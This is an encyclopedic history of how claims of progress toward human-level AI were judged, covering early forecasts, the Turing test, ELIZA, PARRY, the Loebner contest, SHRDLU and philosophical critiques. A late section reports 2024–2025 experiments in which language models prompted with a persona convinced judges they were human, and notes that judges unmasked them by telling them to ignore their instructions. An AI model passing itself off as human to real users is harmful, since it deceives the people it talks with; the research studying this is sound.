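# How claims of progress toward human-level AI were judged before deep learning

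## What was claimed, who judged it, and what the evidence had to show

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science concerned with machines that do things for which people need intelligence. Most of its founders wanted to build human-level AI, a machine able to do the broad range of intellectual work that people can do. Since the early 2000s, some researchers have called much the same goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), to stress breadth over skill at any one task. For decades nobody came close to building such a machine, so researchers, funders and critics argued over indirect signs of progress, such as a program that proved theorems, a program that beat a champion, or a design for a system that did not yet run. Their arguments changed around 2012, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, started to displace older methods.

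Most work in the first three decades was symbolic AI, in which programmers write facts and rules as symbols and a program reasons by manipulating them. Other researchers built neural networks, which are webs of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells, with connections that change during training. Funding for neural networks shrank after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple networks had strict limits. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, puts the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973. Several histories date the first downturn to about 1973, when the US military research agency cut its AI spending and the Lighthill report led the British government to end most of its support. Investment returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply the rules of human specialists to one narrow job. Muehlhauser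 thinks this second wave of enthusiasm was mainly about commercial products and had little to do with human-level AI. The phrase "AI winter", meaning a collapse of funding and confidence after inflated promises, comes from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers warned that one might be coming. It came before the end of the decade, and by the 1990s much of the field had split into specialities such as computer vision, planning and statistical machine learning.

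### Two early statements of the goal

The name "artificial intelligence" entered circulation through a grant application. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for money to bring ten men to Dartmouth College for two months in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They listed seven topics, including language, "neuron nets", self-improvement, abstraction and the role of randomness in creative thought. They thought a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a single summer. They also thought the main obstacle was the lack of good programs, and that the machines' limited speed and memory were secondary.

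The Dartmouth summer was a disappointment. John McCarthy, whose idea it had been, recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that most people came for short stays that did not all overlap, did no real joint work and wrote no report. He wrote that he and Minsky "had theories." Only two groups brought results from running programs: Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that learned to play checkers, and Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic.

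The best-known forecasts of the period came from Simon and Newell, two of the creators of the Logic Theorist. Their paper *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) is the published version of an address Simon gave to a society of operations researchers on 14 November 1957. According to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon told his audience that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He also made four predictions, each for the next ten years, which set a deadline of November 1967.

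One prediction was that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* gives the end date as 11 May 1997. The win came twenty-nine and a half years late, and Deep Blue never held the title.

Simon and Newell also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A strong early candidate is the Robbins conjecture, a statement about the axioms of Boolean algebra that had been open for six decades. William McCune's program EQP proved it in 1996, using eight days of computer time. *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013) describes the result as having "a strong claim" to be the first unsolved problem of mainstream mathematics solved by an automated prover. Whether the theorem was important is partly a matter of taste,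 and a strict reader will date the fulfilment of the prediction later.

The other two predictions are harder to score. One was that a computer would write music that critics would accept as having considerable aesthetic value. In 1957 Simon already had one favourable opinion, from an unnamed "competent judge", of pieces composed by the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois. The music that David Cope's programs produced towards the end of the century is a more serious candidate, but any date for the prediction's fulfilment is open to dispute. The other prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, trace wide acceptance of the computer view of the mind to the years after personal computers reached psychologists'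 laboratories in the late 1970s. The clause about qualitative statements is so loose that it is hard to say when, or whether, most theories qualified.

In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an email exchange with Rapaport, Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again. His list of things computers would eventually do holds up fairly well, but the two that can be dated reasonably clearly came about three decades late.

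### Arrival, partial progress and route

In his talk, Simon claimed that machines could already think about a few things and forecast that they would come to think about everything. He warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were still very few, and he expected a machine with the range of the human mind in "a visible future". The phrase "machines that think" sounds like a claim that human-level AI, or at least real thinking, already exists. The mathematician Richard Bellman took it that way and called it irresponsible to use such words of machines without carefully stating what they meant. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what the words mean when people apply them to human behaviour.

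It helps to keep three claims apart here, because each needs different evidence.

- A claim of arrival is about what a machine can do now, over the whole range of human intellectual work. How its builders got there hardly matters, and one large area of failure is enough to refute it.
- A claim of partial progress is that a system is some of the way to human-level AI. To support it one needs some account of the whole distance: which abilities make up the goal, or which obstacles remain. Without that, a good result might be half of the journey or a thousandth of it.
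- A claim about a route is that a line of research will lead to human-level AI if people continue it. The present system may perform badly. What counts is a reason to think that whatever makes it work on today's problems will go on working on harder and different ones.

The Dartmouth proposal has traces of the last two and nothing of the first. Its central conjecture, that a machine could in principle simulate intelligence, is weaker than any of them because it could be true even if every method known in 1955 failed. The promised "significant advance" was a forecast of partial progress, but McCarthy and colleagues gave no measure of it, so nobody could have shown at the end of the summer whether they had achieved it. The remark about programs and machine capacity comes nearest to describing a route, which was to write better programs for roughly the computers that already existed.

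In practice, writers slid from one claim to another. In a 1967 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky wrote that "today we have the beginnings", meaning machines that played games and handled some ordinary language. He then said he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The beginnings were real, but the passage doesn't argue for how they would lead to that result in that time. By 1982 a writer in *Fortune* was calling this mistake the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program succeed and assume that more work of the same kind will produce a useful thinking machine.

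Some of the most famous claims are poor evidence of what researchers believed. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found other plain errors in the article. Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work that a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in several kinds of work, including some problem solving and face-to-face service, so it is less clear that he was forecasting human-level AI.

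### The judges

Fellow researchers and journal referees had to decide whether a piece of work was sound and worth building on, but they had no common standard for this. Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, written by a former researcher in symbolic AI, lists six sets of criteria that the field borrowed: those of science, engineering, mathematics, philosophy, design and spectacle. The same program could do well on one and badly on another. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected a paper that Newell and Simon submitted with the Logic Theorist as a co-author, yet many people regard the program as the first successful one in AI. Insiders also disagreed about the prospects for human-level AI. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected adult human-level systems within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later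 than that.

Funders had to judge routes to human-level AI because they had to decide whether to pay for the next stage. Robert Morison of the Rockefeller Foundation, a private philanthropy, offered the Dartmouth group $7,500 for five weeks instead of the $13,500 they wanted for two months. In his letter, held by the Rockefeller Archive Center, he called the grant "a modest gamble" on a field still "difficult to grasp very clearly". Public money soon mattered far more. The US Air Force and the Office of Naval Research paid for most of Simon and Newell's early work, and from 1962 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) supported AI on a much larger scale. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Project MAC, a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual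 budget on AI "with few specific objectives". Such funding backed people and a direction, which left the funder with little to check later. The British government faced the same choice, withdrew most of its money in the 1970s and restored it in the 1980s.

Corporate sponsors judged the work more narrowly, by whether it was good for the company. IBM lent staff and credibility to the Dartmouth project, but an internal report from about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI. McCarthy remembered the company as intolerant of the subject from 1959 until about 1983. Such a refusal is weak evidence about the science, since a firm can have good reasons to avoid research that would eventually succeed.

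Outside critics controlled no budgets and had to decide how far to believe the experts. The librarian Mortimer Taube and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus both wrote against the field in the 1960s; Muehlhauser, reading them fifty years later, found Taube's arguments unpersuasive and Dreyfus's largely correct. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories and said he was no expert on computers, made a simpler complaint at a panel in 1961. Minsky had offered to bet that an existing machine, the IBM 704, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" He had a point, because no result can count against a claim that an approach will eventually work if the claim sets no date or condition for giving up.

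### How much a result should change a judge's mind

All of these people faced the same problem of inference: given a new result, how much more should one believe the claim? Probability theory has a convenient tool for this, the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

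To update a belief, write it as odds and multiply by the ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The following figures are illustrative, and no judge of the period used them. Suppose a funder gives odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, that a research route leads to general ability. The funder then sees a result that was 50% likely if the route is good and 10% likely if it is not. The result is five times as likely on a good route, so the odds become 5 to 9 and the probability rises to 5/14, or about 36%. If the result had instead been 60% likely on a good route and 50% likely on a bad one, the ratio would be only 1.2, the odds would become 1.2 to 9, and the probability would rise to about 12%.

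An impressive result can still have a ratio close to 1, if a method with no prospect of general ability could have produced it just as easily. This is why the difference between narrow and general systems matters. A narrow system performs one kind of task and needs reprogramming for another, while a general one can take on tasks its builders did not prepare it for. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, points out that most AI research has followed Minsky's definition of the field, making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Researchers therefore checked whether the machine did the task. It often did, and "without featuring intelligence", because the designers had supplied the necessary knowledge. On this view, the team behind Deep Blue defeated Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer.

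Many weak results can make up for the lack of a strong one if they are independent. Ten such results with a ratio of 1.2 each would multiply to a ratio of about 6 and raise the funder's estimate from 10% to about 41%. But the early programs were far from independent. Many used the same technique, searching through a tree of possible steps, and their creators usually chose the examples. If the technique breaks down on larger problems, all ten results lose their value as evidence.

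Narrow work has a good defense. Brooks, in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, insists that researchers took up games and toy blocks because they could make progress on them with the tools they had, and that general intelligence remained the goal. Tree search came out of game playing and became a basic tool of computer science. So a narrow program can support the claim that an approach leads toward general intelligence, provided that its technique carries over to other tasks. The evidence is then the technique's success on those tasks, and the original performance adds little.

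The hardest part of the ratio to judge is the denominator, the chance of seeing the result if the claim is false. In the 1950s nobody knew what narrow methods could do. Many early researchers believed that great chess required the principles behind all intelligent behaviour, so to them a champion program would have been very strong evidence. Deep Blue, examining some 200 million positions a second, showed that a machine could win without general ability. Experts still disagreed about how it had won. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), a pair of commentaries, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan credited "brute calculating ability", while Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata attributed most of the machine's improvement since 1996 to better chess knowledge. They agreed that computers were still far behind people in complex everyday settings.

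Readers disagreed about the Robbins proof in much the same way. A 1996 newspaper report said that people would have called the proof creative if a human had thought of it. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, class the method as brute-force search, a refined way of generating and testing candidates. If they are right, the proof is good evidence that computers can search well but weak evidence of anything broader, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

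## Conversation that passes for human

The mathematician Alan Turing devised the best-known test for human-level AI, which uses only typed conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator sits in a separate room from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and questions them by teleprinter so that their voices can't be heard. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

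Later in the paper, a man plays the woman's part. Most people now know a simpler version of the game, in which a judge has to tell a person from a machine. The judge can ask about any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer to the sum comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by 100.

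Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. People have often read this forecast as a pass mark, but his standard was the comparison with the man, for which he gave no number.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, set out the reasoning as a syllogism. Slightly expanded, it runs:

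- People are intelligent, and their conversation shows it.
- Behaviour is the only practical evidence of intelligence, so anything that behaves indistinguishably from an intelligent agent is intelligent.
- This machine's conversation is indistinguishable from a person's.
- Therefore this machine is intelligent.

On this argument, passing the test is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary. Turing accepted that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person, but he said this objection need not trouble anyone if a machine did pass. Philosophers have mostly attacked the premise about behaviour. The premise about indistinguishable conversation ran into practical problems much earlier, because very simple programs could make it look true.

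### ELIZA and PARRY

Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built ELIZA in the mid-1960s. His paper *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains the program's method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program scans the sentence for keywords and selects the one with the highest rank, here "you". It then tries that keyword's templates until one fits. The template (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words, splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching rule for the reply is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), so ELIZA replaces the 3 with the third part and prints "What makes you think I hate you". It would treat a nonsense word in place of "hate" the same way. If it finds no keyword, it prints a stock remark or goes back to something the user typed earlier.

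Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming to know nothing about boats. The user supplies the missing knowledge and credits the program with it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the machine in private. Block adds that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to probe it.

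Weizenbaum published the rules to dispel the illusion that the program understood people, expecting readers to think that they could have written it themselves. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he had wanted to study how people come to mistake such a program for AI, and another programmer's copy spread over the early ARPA computer network and encouraged that mistake. His published sample conversation seems to have been genuine, since *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that researchers got the original code running again and it reproduced the dialogue except in two places.

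PARRY, which Kenneth Colby's group built at Stanford, imitated a paranoid patient. It classified each message from the interviewer as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, adjusted three numbers that stood for fear, anger and mistrust, and picked a reply from prepared lists. The group also ran controlled trials, which was unusual at the time. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) describes a trial in which eight psychiatrists each interviewed a real patient and PARRY by teletype and rated how paranoid the answers were. Nobody told them that one of the patients was a program. Another 33 psychiatrists rated transcripts. Of the 41 judges, 20 found the real patient more paranoid overall, 15 found PARRY more paranoid, and six rated them equally.

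Colleagues in AI were curious whether judges could tell which one was the machine if asked directly. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, mailed pairs of transcripts to a new group of 100 psychiatrists and to 100 computer scientists. Of those who replied, 21 of 41 psychiatrists and 32 of 67 computer scientists chose correctly. Both groups did about as well as chance.

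This was a much easier test for the program than Turing's. The judges could not ask questions, and the psychiatrists who conducted the interviews were not trying to unmask anybody. Colby and Hilf said that PARRY would fail if the interviewers were expert in both psychiatry and computing. They then made a version that chose its replies at random and ignored whatever the interviewer typed. *Multidimensional Evaluation of a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (Colby and Hilf, 1975) reports that 69 psychiatrists compared its transcripts with a real patient's, and only 34 identified the machine. Judges were about as likely to be fooled by random replies as by PARRY's (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so their confusion was no evidence that PARRY was any good. Random replies could pass because people expect odd and evasive answers from a paranoid patient.

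Colby and Hilf thought that judges were more useful for rating separate qualities of a conversation. On scales for thought disorder and bizarreness, psychiatrists rated the random version clearly worse than PARRY, and PARRY worse than the patients. *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1974) gives ratings for understanding language, out of nine, of 5.25 for an early version, 5.48 for a later one and 7.42 for patients. The later version had closed about a tenth of the gap with patients. These ratings measure partial progress, but only towards imitating one kind of patient in one kind of interview.

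### The Loebner contest and Shieber's critique

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, offered a prize for programs that took a version of Turing's test in public. A committee spent almost two years planning the first contest, which took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Shieber was one of the referees. The organisers knew that no program could pass an open test, so they restricted it. Each participant, human or program, kept to one announced topic, and the judges had to chat naturally, without "trickery or guile". The ten judges were members of the public who had answered a newspaper advertisement and had no special knowledge of computers.

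Each judge had about seven minutes with each of eight terminals. Six were connected to programs and two to people. There would have been four people, but equipment failures removed two. The judges ranked the terminals from least to most human and then drew a line where they thought the people began. On average, they ranked both people as more human than every program. But they put a program on the human side of the line eight times out of a possible sixty, and five of those errors concerned the winner, a program by Joseph Weintraub that earned him $1,500. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who was talking about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them thought no human could know that much about Shakespeare.

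Some of these errors may have come from the scoring. The judges knew that people were operating at least two of the terminals. There were exactly two, so a judge who took Clay for a machine had to count some machine as a person to follow the rules. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that this could have forced an error in only two cases.

Weintraub's announced topic was "whimsical conversation", which is more a style than a subject. His program used ELIZA's old methods and often repeated a judge's words with the pronouns mangled. Judges could take its nonsense for whimsy and any reply that happened to fit for wit. Shieber called this "PARRY's finesse" and thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole. When Shieber asked him how he would expose his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, but the rules did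 not allow that.

Shieber thought that the restrictions had ruined the test. Turing chose conversation because it can cover any subject, and success at small talk about dry martinis does not show that a machine's conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. Yet a narrow topic does not make the task easy. The referees could not agree whether a question about marmosets in the Washington zoo counted as a question about Washington.

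Shieber also objected to holding an annual contest for a goal so far away. He imagined a prize for human-powered flight founded in 1492. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first year, and for the next twenty-five years everyone builds bigger springs, while the studies of anatomy and bird flight that will eventually matter win nothing. After the Boston contest, Epstein said he had learned how little progress there had been since ELIZA. Shieber replied that there had been a good deal of progress, but in many small results that nobody could yet use to make programs converse better.

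His point applies to any test meant to be sufficient proof of human-level AI. Passing an open test with alert judges would be strong evidence that a machine had reached that level. But a program that fools 20% of judges is not necessarily closer to it than one that fools 10%, because it may only have a better disguise. Researchers later had to design separate tests for partial progress. The Loebner organisers dropped the topic limits within a few years, but entrants kept using disguises. *Human-Computer Conversation* mentions a 1998 winner that posed as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. In 2014 Eugene Goostman, a program posing as a 13-year-old boy, convinced 33% of the judges at an event run by the University of Reading, as *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) notes. That met the figure in Turing's forecast, fourteen years later than he had predicted.

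### Why behaviour might not be enough

Block argued in 1981 that passing the test would not prove intelligence, even with excellent judges and no limits on topic. The number of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Suppose a team of programmers picks out all the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the judge types again, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but in Block's view it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. So it matters how a machine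 produces its answers. John McCarthy wanted someone who knows the program to advise the examiner, which would help with the same problem.

The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Suppose the judge takes thirty turns and chooses from only a thousand sentences at each one, far fewer than a real judge could. The table would then have to cover 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that passes the hour-long test must therefore use general methods of some kind to work out its replies from something vastly smaller than the table.

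Block can grant that the table could not exist, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But someone judging real machines wants to know how likely an unintelligent machine is to pass, and a table that cannot exist does not raise that likelihood. Templates like ELIZA's are a greater concern because they are small and easy to build, and the calculation of the table's size does not show how far a much larger set of templates could go. The calculation also does little to rule out a table in a short test, since three turns would require only a billion entries under the same assumptions.

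In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued against a different claim, that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. He imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the program would do, but he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

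Searle's critics at Berkeley replied that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese. A defender of the critics' reply can insist that the system might understand even if the man doesn't, since processes in a person's brain do many things that the person cannot report or explain. Searle thinks it absurd to credit such a process with understanding when it has only rules about which squiggle follows which. He accuses his opponents of assuming that the system understands, which is what they need to prove, and they can accuse him of assuming that it doesn't.

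The dispute over Searle's argument matters less for judging progress than its fame suggests, because Searle assumes that the machine answers perfectly. Human-level AI is about the ability to do intellectual work, and a machine that could answer anything as well as a person could do much of that work whether or not it understood anything. Even if Searle is right that such a machine has no mind, it could still reach human level in this practical sense.

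### Winograd schemas

Another response to ELIZA and its successors was to test programs on language without asking them to pass for human. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of Winograd schemas, pairs of nearly identical sentences in which a pronoun refers to different things. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a program that always picks the first noun gets one right and one wrong. The program can't avoid the question by changing the subject or making a joke, and nobody has to judge whether it seems human. Levesque hoped that only a machine with ordinary knowledge of things like suitcases would do well.

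For years programs did no better than guessing on the Winograd Schema Challenge. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first score above chance was 57.1%, in 2018. A year later RoBERTa reached 90.1%. RoBERTa is a language model that learned to fill in missing words in a very large body of text, and researchers then trained it further on pronoun problems. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reviews several systems of this type that passed 90%.

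RoBERTa could not hold a conversation, let alone do the range of work that people do, so its high score was weak evidence that human-level AI had arrived. The paired sentences had defeated the tricks known in 2011, but they were much less of an obstacle to a program that could pick up associations from more text than anyone could read. The score looks like stronger evidence in hindsight that training on text could lead toward human-level AI, because larger models trained this way went on to do far more than resolve pronouns.

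### The experiments of 2024 and 2025

Those larger models also revived Turing's game. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had each judge talk with one partner for five minutes. Judges decided that GPT-4 was human 54% of the time, compared with 22% for ELIZA and 67% for real people. The paper's title is a little strong, since judges still identified real people as human more often than they did GPT-4.

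The next experiment was closer to Turing's design. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. Some models had only background on the game and recent news, and brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also given the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang and doesn't know much about the world.

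| Program | Undergraduates chose it as the human | Prolific participants chose it | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A judge who guessed blindly would choose the program half the time. With its persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than that in both groups, so judges picked it over the real person more often than not. Jones and Bergen concluded that it had passed, and by Turing's standard it is hard to disagree. If this is the experiment that counts, Turing's forecast was off by about twenty-five years. His estimate of the memory was also far too low. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at sixteen binary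 digits each take up more than six thousand times the storage he expected. The 70% figure is a low bar, though, since judges correctly identified ELIZA, a program from 1966, only 77% of the time.

The persona makes the result harder to interpret, because it doubled GPT-4.5's score, from 36% to 73%, without any change to the underlying model. Jones and Bergen reply that taking on a role easily is part of what makes a model flexible, and that tricks alone can't explain a win, since the program has to seem more human than an actual person in the same game. That is a fair answer to the charge that GPT-4.5 is just another ELIZA, because ELIZA faced the same judges and lost badly. But the score doesn't measure intelligence, and Jones and Bergen don't treat it as if it did. They describe the test as fundamentally one of humanlikeness, to weigh alongside other evidence, and are more concerned that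 such programs could stand in for people without anyone noticing.

The judges' behaviour supports that reading. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing's sample questions do, in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. The judges who did best typed something bizarre or told the program to ignore its instructions, much as Weintraub had wanted to do in 1991. One of the most reliable reasons judges gave for their choices was that the person hadn't known something any AI would know.

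## Programs that work in a small artificial world

ELIZA could chat about any subject because its rules didn't depend on what the words meant. Other programmers of the 1960s and early 1970s wanted their programs to take meaning into account, so they sharply limited what the programs had to deal with. Many worked in a microworld, a small artificial domain, such as a table of toy blocks, in which the programmer specifies everything relevant in advance. They intended to solve a problem like language or planning in miniature and then enlarge the world until it resembled the real one.

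An early program of this kind was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell, Shaw and Simon developed from the late 1950s. A user described a puzzle as a starting position, a goal and a list of permitted operations. GPS looked for a difference between the current position and the goal, then for an operation that would reduce it. If it could not yet carry out that operation, it first worked on making the operation possible. This method solved exercises in logic and the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. GPS was general in the sense that it used the same method each time, but each puzzle was still a microworld because a person had already decided which details mattered.

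### SHRDLU

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, the most admired microworld program, as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Winograd (1971) wrote in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* that he believed a computer can't deal reasonably with language unless it "understands" the subject. He limited the subject to a simulated table with blocks, pyramids, a box and a robot arm, shown on a screen. A person typed commands and questions in English. His book on the program came out in 1972.

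*Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Winograd, 1974) includes a long sample conversation with SHRDLU. When the person asked for a big red block, SHRDLU first moved a green one off the top of it. When the person typed "grasp the pyramid", it replied that it didn't understand which of the three pyramids was meant. Soon afterwards it mentioned a pyramid in the box, and from then on it took "the pyramid" to mean that one. After the person defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, SHRDLU reported that there were none on the table and built one on request. Asked a series of "why" questions, it answered that it had moved a pyramid to clear a cube, cleared the cube to build a stack, and built the stack "because you asked me to".

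Those explanations came from the way SHRDLU worked. It kept a list of facts such as (SUPPORT B1 B2), meaning that block B1 supports object B2, and it treated each concept as a small procedure. To clear the top of a block, it checked whether the block supported anything. If so, it ran the procedure for getting rid of that object and checked again. When nothing was left, it recorded the block as clear. Each procedure could set goals for others, so grasping B1 while the hand held B2 produced a chain of goals: grasp B1, get rid of B2, put B2 on the table, move the hand to a free spot. SHRDLU answered "why" with the goal one step up the chain and "how" with the goals below. Its explanations were therefore true accounts of what it had done, which ELIZA could not give.

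SHRDLU used the same facts to interpret sentences. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two meanings, depending on whether the pyramid is already on the block or the block is already in the box. The program looked for a blue pyramid on a block, found none, and chose the other meaning.

This method depends on a complete and correct list of facts. SHRDLU had the size, colour and position of every object from the start, so it never had to recognise a block in poor light or cope with one that slipped. Its knowledge of even this small world had odd gaps. When asked whether one pyramid could support another, it answered that it did not know, because the table held no example and the program could not examine its own procedures.

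Winograd listed other failings in 1974. SHRDLU could not handle hypothetical statements, and it could take in only a few kinds of new information. He thought a more basic fault was that it had almost no model of what the speaker was trying to do. His example was "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." If the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, the table broke. If the speaker has just asked for furniture polish, it was the bottle. No number of extra blocks would teach a program that. (Levesque's pronoun tests, the Winograd schemas, take their name from Winograd's examples of this sort.)

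By then Winograd had stopped work on SHRDLU and started over on different principles. According to Meaningness, by 1986 he thought he had fooled himself and the field, because the program only appeared to understand. The same essay calls SHRDLU perhaps the most spectacular demonstration in the history of AI and credits it with sustaining confidence in symbolic methods for fifteen years. His later verdict seems a little harsh, since SHRDLU did show that grammar, word meaning and reasoning can correct one another while a program reads a sentence. The problem was the plan to enlarge the program's world, because the sample conversation gave no evidence that this would work.

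### The first-step objection

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had seen the same thing happen in machine translation. Researchers solved a large number of problems in the first years and thought a working system was close, but they had solved the easy problems, and the few that remained were very hard. He called the mistake the "first step fallacy". Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, turned it into an argument against the whole field. Set out in steps, it runs:

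- A program performs a simplified version of a task.
- This is progress toward the full task only if the remaining steps are of the same kind, so that more work of the same sort would complete them.
- The programmer simplified the task by leaving things out, and those may be exactly the things that need a different method.
- So the program's success does not show, by itself, that anyone is nearer to doing the full task.

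Two editors of a well-known anthology defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus wrote that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon.

I can't see a good way to deny the argument's conclusion, but it is modest. It leaves open whether the remaining steps are of the same kind, and a researcher can try to show that they are. Physicists also start with simplified cases, such as a surface without friction. This is justified because they can add friction back and calculate its effect.

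Researchers had a harder time when they tried to make their programs handle the real world. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* said that on harder and more practical problems, the laboratory could no longer divide programs cleanly into parts such as pattern recognition and planning. For example, if a line faded while the vision program was examining it, the line might be a reflection. That would suggest a shiny surface, which might identify the object and change the robot's whole plan. Danny Hillis, who first visited the laboratory as a student in 1974, recalled that "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that" and that the new methods didn't seem to work on larger problems (quoted in Muehlhauser).

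Dreyfus argued for a much stronger conclusion, that the remaining steps were of a different kind and digital computers could not take them. His evidence was partly a pattern of early success and later stagnation in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and partly a theory about what people do instead. In his account, a chess player notices the interesting part of the board before examining each piece. People also see which features of a problem are essential, and they settle the meaning of a word only as far as the occasion requires. Dreyfus thought computers could manage without these abilities in rote tasks and simple formal problems. He expected little from computers in complex formal problems such as chess, and nothing in open-ended activities such as everyday language. He thought significant progress there would need "computers of an entirely different sort",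 of which the brain was the only known example.

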